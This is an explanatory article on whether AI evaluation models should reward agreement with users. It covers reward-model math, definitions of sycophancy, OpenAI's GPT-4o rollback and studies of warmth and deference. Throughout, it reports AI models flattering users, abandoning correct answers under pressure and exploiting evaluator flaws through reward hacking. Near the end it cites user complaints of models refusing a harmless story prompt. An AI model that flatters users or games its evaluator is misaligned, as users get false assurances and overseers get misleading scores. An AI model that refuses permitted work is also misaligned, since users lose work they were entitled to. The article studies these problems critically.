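# Whether AI evaluation models should be tuned to tell people what they want to hear

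## What evaluation models do and three ways they can be agreeable

An evaluation model, or evaluator, is an AI system that scores, ranks or otherwise judges the outputs of other AI systems. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rely on evaluators because training and testing produce far more text than people can grade. Most evaluators are either reward models, which give each response a numerical score, or LLM judges, which are language models prompted to grade responses. People tend to like hearing that they are right, and an evaluator's scores can come to reflect that preference, by accident or by design. Whether they should is a hard question, partly because some agreement is deserved and partly because evaluators can be agreeable in largely unrelated ways.

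### How a reward model learns from people's choices

A reward model learns from preference data, which are records of the response chosen from two or more options. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark and tests more than 100 reward models on it, describes the usual format as a prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one. The labels can come from people, automatic checks or other language models.

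Suppose an analyst at a retailer believes that an advertising campaign raised sales, and asks an AI assistant to confirm it. The data show a lift of 1.2%, with a 95% interval from -0.8% to 3.2%. They suggest a lift, but are compatible with anything from a slight drop in sales to a 3% rise, including no effect. The assistant drafts two responses, one confirming that the campaign worked and the other explaining that the data are inconclusive. When a person chooses between them, that choice becomes a row of preference data.

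To get from such rows to a score, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents as the canonical method. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If response A has score a and response B has score b, the probability that a person prefers A is

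P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^-(a - b))

Suppose the reward model gives the cautious response 2.0 and the confirming response 1.0. The gap is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^-1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 people in 100 would pick the cautious response. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the gap matters. In training, the penalty for each row is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person picked the cautious response and 1.31 if they picked the confirming one, which the model gave a probability of only 27%. In the second case, training shifts the two scores to raise that probability.

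The formula does not record why a person chose a response. Someone may pick the confirming response because it is clearly written or because it says what they hoped to hear, and its score goes up either way.

LLM judges don't go through this kind of training. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study built around an AI dental hygiene coach, defines a judge as a language model prompted to apply criteria, or a rubric that sets them out in writing, to another model's output. The judge may mark a single response out of ten, pick the better of two, or rate a response against a reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives templates for all three formats. It also reprints an influential prompt that instructs the judge to be impartial and to disregard the order of the responses, their length and the names of the assistants. The prompt contains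 no instruction about whether a response agrees with the user.

### What the scores are for

The best-known use of a score is to train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to a set of prompts. A reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty discourages the policy from drifting too far from the starting model.

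Scores can also determine which response a user sees. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N candidate responses to one prompt, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the model, but a bias in the evaluator still affects what the user reads. If fifteen drafts of the sales report are cautious and the sixteenth announces success, an evaluator biased toward success will give the sixteenth the highest score.

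The third use is measurement. People commonly report the fraction of a system's answers that a judge marks correct, a practice that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) aims to fix. This use doesn't change any model, but it affects what readers of the result believe and perhaps whether someone decides to buy or release the system.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats reward signals and benchmark scores as versions of one measurement problem. Each stands in for something harder to observe, and each can improve while the thing itself remains uncertain. This is a fair reason to discuss reward models and judges together, but the harm from an error depends on how the model is used. An error in a benchmark misleads its readers until someone reruns the benchmark, whereas an error in a reward model becomes part of how the trained system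 treats everyone who uses it.

### Sycophancy and agreement that is warranted

Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising a user when the evidence or the merits do not warrant it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it similarly, as the tendency to affirm a user's stance even when it conflicts with factual accuracy or sound judgment. The condition in each definition matters because agreement is often correct.

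*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) turned the condition into a measurement. Its grader, an LLM judge, labels the user's claim before it assesses how the response treated that claim. A claim can be valid, partly valid, invalid (the Great Wall is visible from space), unsupported (turmeric cures arthritis) or contested (remote work is more productive). Two further labels cover claims that an outsider cannot settle with evidence, namely those resting on faith or values and those about personal experience ("My boss yelled at me today"). The analyst's belief is unsupported, because data could in principle support it and nothing refutes it, but the data at hand do not back it up. If the interval had run from 0.6% to 1.8%, the confirming response would have been correct and not sycophantic.

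Matters of taste need separate handling. If the analyst prefers bar charts to line charts, a response that uses bar charts respects that preference. Malik and colleagues built one part of their benchmark around questions with many equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A sound reward model should score "red" and "green" similarly and rank both above any wrong answer. When the candidates are equally good, choosing the one the user likes does not reduce accuracy. Reports of personal experience need a different default, since the assistant cannot check whether the boss yelled. Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat such reports as grounded in reality unless the claim itself has specific features that would concern a mental health professional.

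Their scheme also records the harm an error could do in either direction, since challenging a user who is right can do harm too, for instance by discouraging a correct medical decision. Three of the authors labelled 299 prompts and responses for inappropriate agreement and, after discussing their differences, were unanimous on about 91% of them. The automated grader matched the human majority on 275. In the other 24 cases, it flagged inappropriate agreement where most of the people saw none. Using such a grader to penalise sycophancy will probably also penalise some deserved agreement.

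Warmth is a separate matter. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a response is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user gives a cue such as a belief or a hope, the response shifts towards that cue, and the shift damages epistemic integrity, which includes factual grounding, proper caveats and independent judgement. Politeness and empathy alone do not meet the test. Li and colleagues have tried the rule on only 48 items, so it is still unclear how consistently people can apply it, but it works well on the sales example. A curt "Yes, it worked" about an ambiguous result is neither warm nor honest, while a response that sympathises with the analyst and then explains the ambiguity is both.

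*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes regressive agreement, which is going along with a user who is wrong, from progressive agreement, which is going along with a user who is right. The study tested three chatbots on mathematical and medical questions and then disputed their answers, arguing for the truth when the chatbot had been wrong and against it when the chatbot had been right. It counted every change of answer as sycophantic, so most of its headline rate of 58.19% is behaviour that a user would want. Changes from wrong to right account for 43.52 percentage points of that rate, and changes from right to wrong account for 14.66.

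Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) applied the distinction to reward models in *One Bias After Another*. They inserted a suggested answer into the user's message and checked whether the reward model's top score moved to it. They kept only questions on which the reward model had ranked the correct answer first without any suggestion. This filter matters for interpreting any such test, because using the user's suggestion may be sensible when the reward model would have been wrong anyway. That justification doesn't apply when the top score moves from the correct answer to the user's wrong one.

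### Agreement bonus, leniency and deference

An agreement bonus is extra score that an evaluator gives a response for agreeing with the user, with quality held fixed. In a reward model, the bonus usually comes from the preference data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* describes how a reward model trained on comparisons can learn an "agreement is good" heuristic if people's choices favoured responses that matched their premises. In an LLM judge, the bonus can come from the rubric. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write a rubric for supportiveness, without any mention of sycophancy, the rubric rewarded responses that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position".

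The bonus is normally hidden because a reward model outputs a single number. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, made it visible by building the reward as a weighted sum of 89 separately scored behaviours. They found an incentive for sycophancy among the fitted weights, where a developer can read and change it. Because agreement can be sincere, they scored sycophancy by deleting the user's opinion from the prompt, generating new responses and checking whether the substance changed. An evaluator can be tested similarly by scoring the same two responses with and without the analyst's opinion in the prompt. The test is imperfect because removing the opinion can change what a good response has to contain (a paragraph correcting the analyst's belief looks odd once the belief is gone). Still, if the confirming response scored much higher with the opinion present,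 that would be hard to explain without a bonus for agreement.

Leniency is the tendency to pass bad work along with good. A judge can be lenient even when there is no user whose opinion it could agree with. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found that LLM judges recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones. They call this an agreeableness bias, which is easily confused with the agreement bonus, but a lenient judge would pass a bad report that contradicts the analyst as readily as one that flatters the analyst. At the extreme, a judge that passes everything would give a system a score of 100% whatever the system's true accuracy.

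Deference is the tendency of an evaluator to change its verdict to suit the person asking, without new evidence. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) starts from the observation that language models often give up their answers when a user disputes them in the next turn, and contrasts this with settings where a model acts as judge. The contrast matters for where deference can occur, because someone can object when a judge reviews an analyst's report in a chat window, but not when it scores ten thousand transcripts overnight. An agreement bonus favours the user in the transcript under review, while deference favours whoever requested the verdict, and these may be different people who want opposite verdicts.

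The table applies each habit to the sales example. The scores are invented and continue from the 1.0 and 2.0 used earlier. Each cell gives the confirming response first and the cautious response second.

| Evaluator | Analyst states no belief | Analyst believes the campaign worked | Analyst then disputes the verdict, with no new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 1.0 / 2.0 | 1.0 / 2.0 | 1.0 / 2.0 |
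| Pays an agreement bonus of 1.5 | 1.0 / 2.0 | 2.5 / 2.0 | 2.5 / 2.0 |
| Lenient | 1.9 / 2.0 | 1.9 / 2.0 | 1.9 / 2.0 |
| Deferential | 1.0 / 2.0 | 1.0 / 2.0 | 2.3 / 2.0 |

With the bonus, the Bradley-Terry probability that the cautious response wins falls from 73% to 38%. A smaller bonus of 0.5 would leave it ahead, at 62%. Best-of-N selection between these two drafts would then still return the right one, but a policy in training would get a weaker push towards caution, and a slightly better-written flattering response would win. The lenient evaluator barely separates the two responses, at 52%, whatever the analyst believes. Because the faults differ in these ways, one check will not find all three. Deleting the user's opinion exposes a bonus but misses leniency, which shows up only when the evaluator scores work known to be bad.

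All three are properties of the evaluator, as distinct from a policy that learns to please its evaluator. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed scores, classes sycophancy in trained models as one such exploit. The policy learns that agreement reliably earns high reward and produces more of it. The sycophancy then results from a flaw in the evaluator, its bonus for agreement, but that is not the only possible cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user directly before the question and saw inappropriate agreement rise in all 14 chat models they tested, by about 7 percentage points on average, with no evaluator involved at that point. Earlier training may have made the models susceptible, but the experiment is a reason to test the evaluator itself before inferring from a flattering assistant that the evaluator is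 biased.

### A word that researchers use in different ways

The definitions above are stricter than common usage. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts sycophantic behaviours by whether the output favours the user's position or the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. Forty-four of the papers cover openly giving in to the user on a checkable claim. Only one covers tacitly lowering standards to match an assumption about the user's ability, which is close to what one would fear from an agreeable reviewer.

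Ye and colleagues then asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours. About 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed on what it is. The average rating across all the experts had a reliability of 0.96, where 1 means perfect consistency, but a single expert's rating had a reliability of only 0.18. Most of them considered it sycophantic to favour a user's position, whether openly or subtly. Among behaviours directed at the person, they generally counted open flattery as sycophantic but not softened feedback.

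These differences affect results. *SycEval*, which measures whether models give in to factual rebuttals, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT, a benchmark of social validation in advice-giving, ranks Gemini as the least. Papers also use the same term differently. Ye and colleagues at one point describe progressive sycophancy as agreement with an incorrect rebuttal, the reverse of what Fanous and colleagues meant.

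In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) question whether "sycophancy" is the right word at all. The word comes from ancient Athens, where "sycophant" came to mean someone who used false accusations for personal gain. Sycophancy also implies a motive and an audience. The researchers identified five ways of measuring it, including invented personas, the follow-up question "Are you sure?" and grading by another model. None of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive the behaviour. Without such evidence, they argue, researchers should use plainer terms such as "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment".

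The criticism is somewhat weaker now, because Ye and colleagues describe later work that did ask users what they find sycophantic. It also applies to some measures of evaluators more than others. An agreement bonus is the difference between two scores, so anyone can compute it without knowing whether the user felt flattered, but it is hard to judge whether praise is excessive without asking people.

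### Two hard cases

A user can be right without giving reasons. For example, the assistant might leave one region out of the sales data, and the analyst, who knows the business, might write only that the interval is wrong. If the assistant then rechecks the data and corrects the interval, its response deserves a high score because it is correct. This agreement is progressive, meaning that it leads to a correct answer. It needs no bonus because the quality score already reflects its accuracy.

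It is harder to say whether a judge is being deferential when it approved the original interval but reverses itself because the analyst objected. The answer depends on whether a bare objection counts as evidence. One proposal that Ye and colleagues review would define sycophancy as moving further towards the user's position than a rational agent would after seeing the same evidence, with Bayes' rule as the standard. Suppose the analyst is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions of this kind, independently of the judge. An objection then multiplies the odds against the judge's verdict by four. A judge that was 60% sure should drop to about 27% and change its verdict, while one that was 95% sure should drop to about 83% and keep it. Only movement beyond what Bayes' rule justifies counts as deference, so measuring it requires some estimate of how reliable the person is.

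The results of Fanous and colleagues suggest that a judge is not safer if it changes its verdict only when the user supplies reasons. Rebuttals that merely told the chatbot it was wrong produced the most progressive changes, while those that included a citation and an abstract produced the most regressive ones. A language model had written those citations to order, so they looked like evidence but contained none. Definitions of sycophancy also differ. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not count agreement with a valid claim as inappropriate, whereas Li and colleagues allow that even a true response may be sycophantic if the user's insistence displaced independent judgement. The first view is more practical for scoring a single response, since the evaluator sees only the answer and not how the model reached it. The second is better for auditing an evaluator, because a judge that yields to a user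 who happens to be right will probably also yield to one who is wrong.

The other case is a poem. Its author says it took a year to write and asks the assistant to call it wonderful. The poem is middling, with two good images and a metre that breaks where the meaning gives no reason for it. The verdict is partly a matter of taste, and an assistant that prefers plainer verse has no standing to correct the author on that. But anyone can find the broken metre by counting. The request for praise is also a real instruction, and a response that dwells on the two good images follows it without saying anything false. A response that calls the poem a masterpiece goes beyond kindness and makes a false claim. The experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed were fairly clear on this, rating unwarranted praise at 1.74 on a scale from -3 to 3 and deferential tone at 0.21.

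An evaluator with an agreement bonus would prefer a response that calls the poem a "masterpiece" because the author hoped to hear it. A lenient one would pass the same praise for anybody's poem, even if the author had asked for severity. A deferential one, asked to grade the poem itself, would mark it down at first and raise the mark once the author seemed hurt. The rubric from Gaebler and colleagues treats excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback as separate faults, which suggests a way to score the response without assuming that harshness is honesty. The author's plans affect how much the softness matters, but they shouldn't change the mark for the metre. False praise does little harm if the poem is for a birthday card, but it could cost the author money if they are about to pay a printer for five hundred copies.

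## Arguments for rewarding agreement

A person can defend an agreeable evaluator without defending false praise for a poem. They might argue that evaluators exist to predict what users approve of, that users are the authority on their own tastes and experience, or that what a user says is evidence about the truth. They might also argue that people ignore criticism from a cold critic, or that training against agreement produces contrarian models. These arguments support different designs. For instance, the first would justify a bonus for agreement, while the last justifies at most removing a penalty for it.

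### Predicting what users approve of

The simplest argument is that a reward model trained on people's choices is supposed to predict those choices, and people tend to choose responses that agree with them. If both premises hold, leaving out the agreement bonus makes the evaluator less accurate. Suppose only 38 in 100 analysts would pick the cautious sales report. A reward model that predicts 73 has made a forecasting error, even if its standards are good. On this view, the "agreement is good" heuristic that *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* treats as a fault is a correct lesson from the data.

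The second premise holds only to a degree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded the responses in three preference datasets and compared how often people preferred the more agreeable response with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. It was often largest where the user's claim was valid, and in those cases people could have chosen the more agreeable response for its quality rather than its agreement.

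In April 2025 OpenAI unintentionally ran something close to a test of the argument when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. These ratings are about as direct a measure of approval as a developer can get, and they are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and incorporated fresher data.

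Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the model. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy specifically. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the test results over these impressions and launched the model.

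The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI had decided this was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) that night, and on Monday began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

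OpenAI's diagnosis was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company gave no weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives the cautious sales report 2.0 and the confirming one 1.0, while the thumbs signal gives them 1.0 and 3.0. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 - w, then

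cautious report = 2(1 - w) + 1w = 2 - w

confirming report = 1(1 - w) + 3w = 1 + 2w

The confirming report ranks first once the weight w exceeds one third. Below that, the cautious report, which is the right response, still ranks first. A developer could therefore raise w several times and see the right response rank first each time, until one more small increase puts the confirming report ahead.

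The A/B tests in this episode are awkward for the argument from prediction, because they measured approval and the results were good. As far as anyone can tell, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data accurately recorded what people clicked, yet training on it helped produce a model that OpenAI withdrew within days. How much the training contributed is unclear, since OpenAI called its assessment early and said only that each change may have played a part.

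A defender can reply that OpenAI predicted the wrong kind of approval. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, made roughly this argument, blaming too much focus on short-term feedback and promising to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This amendment is sensible and keeps the premise that an evaluator should predict what users approve of. But long-term satisfaction is slow to measure, and it misses errors that users never discover. An analyst who doesn't rerun the campaign won't find out that the report was misleading, and may remain satisfied with it for years.

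OpenAI's later changes relied less on user approval. The company added sycophancy tests to its launch reviews and committed to blocking a launch over a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests look good. It also decided to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional early-testing phase for users. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект починає сперечатися з людьми* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites OpenAI's own figures, in which the share of sycophantic replies in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5.

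The argument works for an evaluator whose only job is forecasting. A product team that wants to predict how many people will press thumbs-up should use a model that accounts for people's liking for agreement. But a policy optimised to maximise that forecast can raise its score by agreeing more, whether or not its answers improve.

### Users as the authority on themselves

Only users can say whether they prefer bar charts, how much medical risk they will accept for a better chance of recovery, or whether a conversation felt supportive, so their answers more or less settle these questions. People also differ, so a single evaluator for everyone will serve many of them badly. OpenAI made this point after the rollback, writing that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". It promised users more control, including a choice of default personalities.

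A single evaluator can fail users whose preferences are in the minority. Suppose 60 users in 100 prefer short reports and 40 prefer long ones, with the content equally good. A reward model fitted to their pooled choices scores short reports higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Best-of-N selection then shows everyone the short report, so 40 users get the version they like less every time.

A personalised reward model avoids this by taking the user into account in the score. The Bradley-Terry formula then describes one person's choices instead of the crowd's:

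P(user u prefers A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^-(r(A, u) - r(B, u)))

Here r(A, u) is the score of response A for user u. The simplest way to compute it is to put a written profile, or a few of the user's past choices, into the text that the reward model reads. Another way is to learn a short list of numbers for each user. The model describes every response by features that are the same for all users, such as brevity and formality, and the user's numbers act as weights:

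r(A, u) = w1(u) × brevity(A) + w2(u) × formality(A) + ...

A new user can start with average weights, which shift with each choice. Because everyone shares the features, the model can learn something about a person from a handful of choices rather than a full dataset.

The features in this method can include more than matters of taste. If one of them tracks agreement with the user, and the analyst keeps picking drafts that confirm what they already thought, the weight on agreement rises just as the weight on brevity does. The people most inclined to reward flattery would then get the evaluators with the largest agreement bonus. Personalisation could make an evaluator worse at judging the analysis even while it improves at choosing charts for the analyst.

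An LLM judge can also come to reward agreement through its rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write several rubrics, and one for "user-centricity" rewarded responses that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation", which summarizes the present argument. This rule works well for judging whether someone is unhappy at work but is dangerous for judging whether their chest pain is harmless, although both are part of the person's own situation. A rubric for social harmony went further and rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

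The same researchers, a team at Meta, ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which giving 14 chat models a short user profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. They designed each of their 3,298 test messages to draw such agreement from an assistant talking to a particular synthetic persona, whom the profile described. Using a different persona's profile had little effect, so the presence of a profile doesn't by itself explain the rise. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

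Even without a profile, a long chat history involving a persona also raised the rate by 1.70 to 2.55 points, including when the persona was someone else's. An equally long history of mathematics, science and coding questions lowered it by 1.45 points. Putting that technical history between the profile and the message reduced the total rise to 2.42 points. A profile seems to matter most when it comes right before the question.

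Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested assistants, not evaluators. An LLM judge is the same sort of model, so a user profile in its prompt might well bias its verdicts, but this is an inference. A reward model that learns a few weights for each user is different enough that the result may not apply to it at all. The study also used synthetic personas with explicit profiles, whereas a real assistant's memory of a user is often incomplete.

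Defenders of personalisation can point out that results varied between models and that one model's rate of inappropriate agreement rose by only 0.3 points, so knowing who the user is doesn't force a model to agree with them. This is fair, though some of the Claude models rarely agreed inappropriately in any condition. It also suggests a compromise in which the personal weights cover style and values while everyone shares the same standard of accuracy. Users would then have authority over their tastes and experience but not over facts, which is as far as the premise about authority extends.

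Some users enjoy praise even when they know it is sycophantic. Caddy (2026), in *I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits*, describes meeting people who love the constant praise that Caddy had found annoying. The title is one user's own account of the appeal. If someone knows that the praise means little and enjoys it anyway, it seems paternalistic to take it away. But an agreement bonus in a shared reward model also affects everyone who takes the praise at face value. And a person who enjoys hearing that their business plan is brilliant may still want to know that the lease has a clause that could bankrupt them. A tone setting that users choose and can switch off would give them the praise they enjoy without building it into the evaluator's standard for a good answer.

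### What a user says is evidence

The argument from evidence is that users often know things a model doesn't, so their beliefs are correlated with the truth. A rational judge uses all the evidence it has, so an evaluator should take into account what the user believes. This argument doesn't depend on what users enjoy.

I see no good way to deny either premise, and some evidence suggests that models already defer more when they should. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models switched to a biased answer more often when their first answer was wrong, perhaps because they were less sure of it. But they also gave up a fair number of correct answers. Appeals to authority swayed them more strongly, whether or not their first answer was right.

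*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) separates the influence of evidence from the influence of pressure. The researchers asked four small open-weight models questions from four datasets, covering general facts, common misconceptions, fact-checking and arithmetic reasoning. After each answer, the researchers either suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", supplied a reference note that supported the correct answer, or gave the same note as the user's own opinion ("I think...").

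| Model | Gave up a correct answer under pressure alone | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected a wrong answer after the same note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The first column covers questions that the model initially got right and the others cover questions that it got wrong, so only the last two are directly comparable. The correction rate falls by about 7 to 15 points between them. A small drop makes sense, since a reference note is usually more trustworthy than an opinion. Oddly, though, the two Llama models gave up most of their correct answers when a user expressed doubt, yet accepted good evidence less often because it came from a user. A defender of deference could fairly argue that such models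 give too little weight to what users say, at least when the users have evidence.

These arguments don't support a fixed bonus for agreeing with the user. A statement should count for more when the speaker is more reliable, but a fixed bonus is the same for everyone. If we read scores as the log-odds that a response is correct, a bonus of 1.5 multiplies the odds by e^1.5, or about 4.5. On a yes-or-no question, that is appropriate if the user is right about 82% of the time. But the evaluator would give the same bonus for agreeing with the head of sales as for agreeing with an intern in their first week, even on topics where both are usually wrong. If the evaluator had already considered the user's statement when judging which response was correct, the bonus would also count the same evidence twice.

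An objection that contains no evidence can still be useful, because it may prompt a model to look again. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that such an objection can work as feedback and lead a model to correct itself if it has room to reason before it answers. With little room, the model is more likely to respond with sycophancy. This is a good reason to let a judge recheck its work when someone complains, with enough room to reason. The score should depend on what the judge finds when it rechecks, which may well confirm the first verdict.

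### Criticism that people will accept

Criticism helps only if the person acts on it. People often dismiss blunt criticism, especially from a critic who seems hostile, and they may be more willing to listen to a response that begins by agreeing with them. If the goal is results, an evaluator should therefore prefer the agreeable response, even if the blunt one is slightly more accurate. Li and colleagues, who oppose sycophancy, accept part of this argument, writing that empathy, validation and rapport-building are "often necessary to maintain engagement and support users". In *I used to love Claude* (2026), a complaint about Anthropic's chatbot, the technology writer Grush recalls valuing it because it felt like talking to "a collaborative partner".

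The obvious objection is that people respond to warmth, which doesn't require agreement. It is less clear whether language models can easily learn to be warm without also learning to agree, but a careful experiment now provides some evidence.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of ChatGPT's 3,667 responses in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations, ranging from a Llama with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o. They tested the original and warm versions of each model on questions with checkable answers about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

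The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on every kind of question. Their error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average, with the largest increase in medicine (8.6 points) and the smallest in trivia (4.9). When the user stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the gap was 11 points. It was 12.1 points when the message also contained an emotional cue, and 6.8 when it contained neither. Among the cues tested without a stated belief, sadness produced the largest gap, at 11.9 points.

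Retraining can harm a model whatever style it teaches, so the researchers checked for that. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm responses were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. The most convincing check used the same conversations with the responses rewritten in a cold style. Three models trained on these did about as well as the originals or better, ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. The warm and cold rewrites may differ in ways other than warmth, but retraining itself doesn't seem to have caused the warm models' extra errors.

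More than half of the 12.1-point gap was present when the user had expressed no belief for the model to agree with. So the warm models were less accurate in general, and sycophancy reduced their accuracy further. Their training data was supposed to contain no new errors. The researchers checked a sample of 50 rewrites against the originals, and if those are typical, a change of tone was enough to make the models less truthful.

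This weakens the simple objection that developers can just make a model warm and keep it honest. Someone who defends agreeable evaluators might now say that warmth and agreement can't be separated, and that people won't listen to an evaluator unless it agrees with them to some extent. But the harm seems to outweigh the benefit. Warmth was supposed to help advice reach people, which does little good if the advice, about their medication for example, is wrong. The extra errors were also worst when users were sad, which is when they might most need a warm adviser.

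Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm has this drawback. When they used a system prompt to tell three models to be warm, the effects were smaller and less consistent. Their training data made many kinds of responses warmer but didn't focus on the harder case of disagreeing warmly. They suggest training on examples of warm disagreement, perhaps from skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but leave open whether either would work. The models are also old now, and they learned from examples rather than an evaluator's scores. I suspect much depends on whether the evaluator scores warmth and accuracy separately. A single score for "supportiveness" can rise because a response is kinder or because it concedes the point, so training on that score wouldn't favor kindness over concession.

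### Evaluators that punish agreement

The last argument is that developers should tolerate a somewhat agreeable evaluator because penalizing agreement would be worse. Such a penalty, like a bonus for agreement, applies regardless of the truth, so a model trained with it may learn to contradict people who are right.

To illustrate the first premise, suppose the sales data had shown a clear lift, with an interval from 0.6% to 1.8%. The confirming report would then deserve the 2.0 and the needlessly cautious one the 1.0. An evaluator that takes off 1.5 for agreeing with the analyst would score them at 0.5 and 1.0, so the worse report would win. The probability it assigns to the correct choice would fall from 73% to 38%, the same drop that a bonus of the same size caused when the data were inconclusive.

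In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and added the correct answer as a tentative suggestion from the user. Models fine-tuned on examples of disagreement with users' false claims accepted the correction 27.4% to 46.7% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 60.9% to 75.2% for models that were only prompted to think step by step.

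A high acceptance rate isn't good in itself, since a model that accepts everything would score 100%. The step-by-step models were very poor at resisting false claims. But Beigi and colleagues also tested their own method, which rewards each step of reasoning for reducing uncertainty about the correct answer, and it did well on both measures. Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, accepted 79.6% of valid corrections when trained this way. When users made false claims, it was accurate 50.3% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the version trained to disagree and 11.5% for the version without either kind of training. Training the model to disagree modestly improved its resistance to false claims but left it rejecting more than half of the valid corrections.

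Ma and colleagues found a similar side effect when they trained models to hold on to correct answers under pressure. On the fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 32.9 percentage points less often after the training, but it also became 53.7 points less likely to correct a mistake when shown a reference note with the evidence. In three of the four models, the training reduced yielding on all four datasets but impaired updating on three of them. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, had rarely given in before, and the training made it give in more. The researchers also examined the models' internals and found that yielding to pressure and updating on evidence depend on many of the same components, which would explain why it is hard to suppress one without impairing the other.

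Training a model both to hold firm and to accept evidence is hard but not impossible. Ma and colleagues also trained models on examples of both skills together. For the same Llama model on the same dataset, yielding then fell by 26.4 points, while correction after a reference note rose by 0.9. Every model still fell short on at least one dataset. *Room to Reconsider* adds that how suppressing sycophancy affects self-correction depends on how much a model can write before it answers, so some of the measured trade-off may come from forcing short replies.

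The wording of an instruction also matters. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) tested six models and found that telling them to avoid sycophancy helped moderately and could backfire. Asking them to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite worked much better, bringing sycophancy close to zero without making the models less responsive to genuine evidence. The difference makes sense because a model can easily satisfy "don't be sycophantic" by disagreeing, whereas disagreeing is not enough to satisfy the second instruction.

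Evidence from users is thinner. Grush complained in July 2026 that the newer Claude models had become pushy and opinionated, and ran a poll with the article. Of 168 votes, 36% went to the option that Claude had become "way too preachy" and pushed back too hard, and 39% went to having had no problems. Readers of an article with that complaint in its headline are not a random sample of users. Most of the article's examples are also about refusals, such as Claude declining to help with a story in which aliens cast doubt on religious history, and Claude accepted the same prompts in a fresh conversation. An inconsistent filter for sensitive topics would explain this at least as well as overtraining against agreement.

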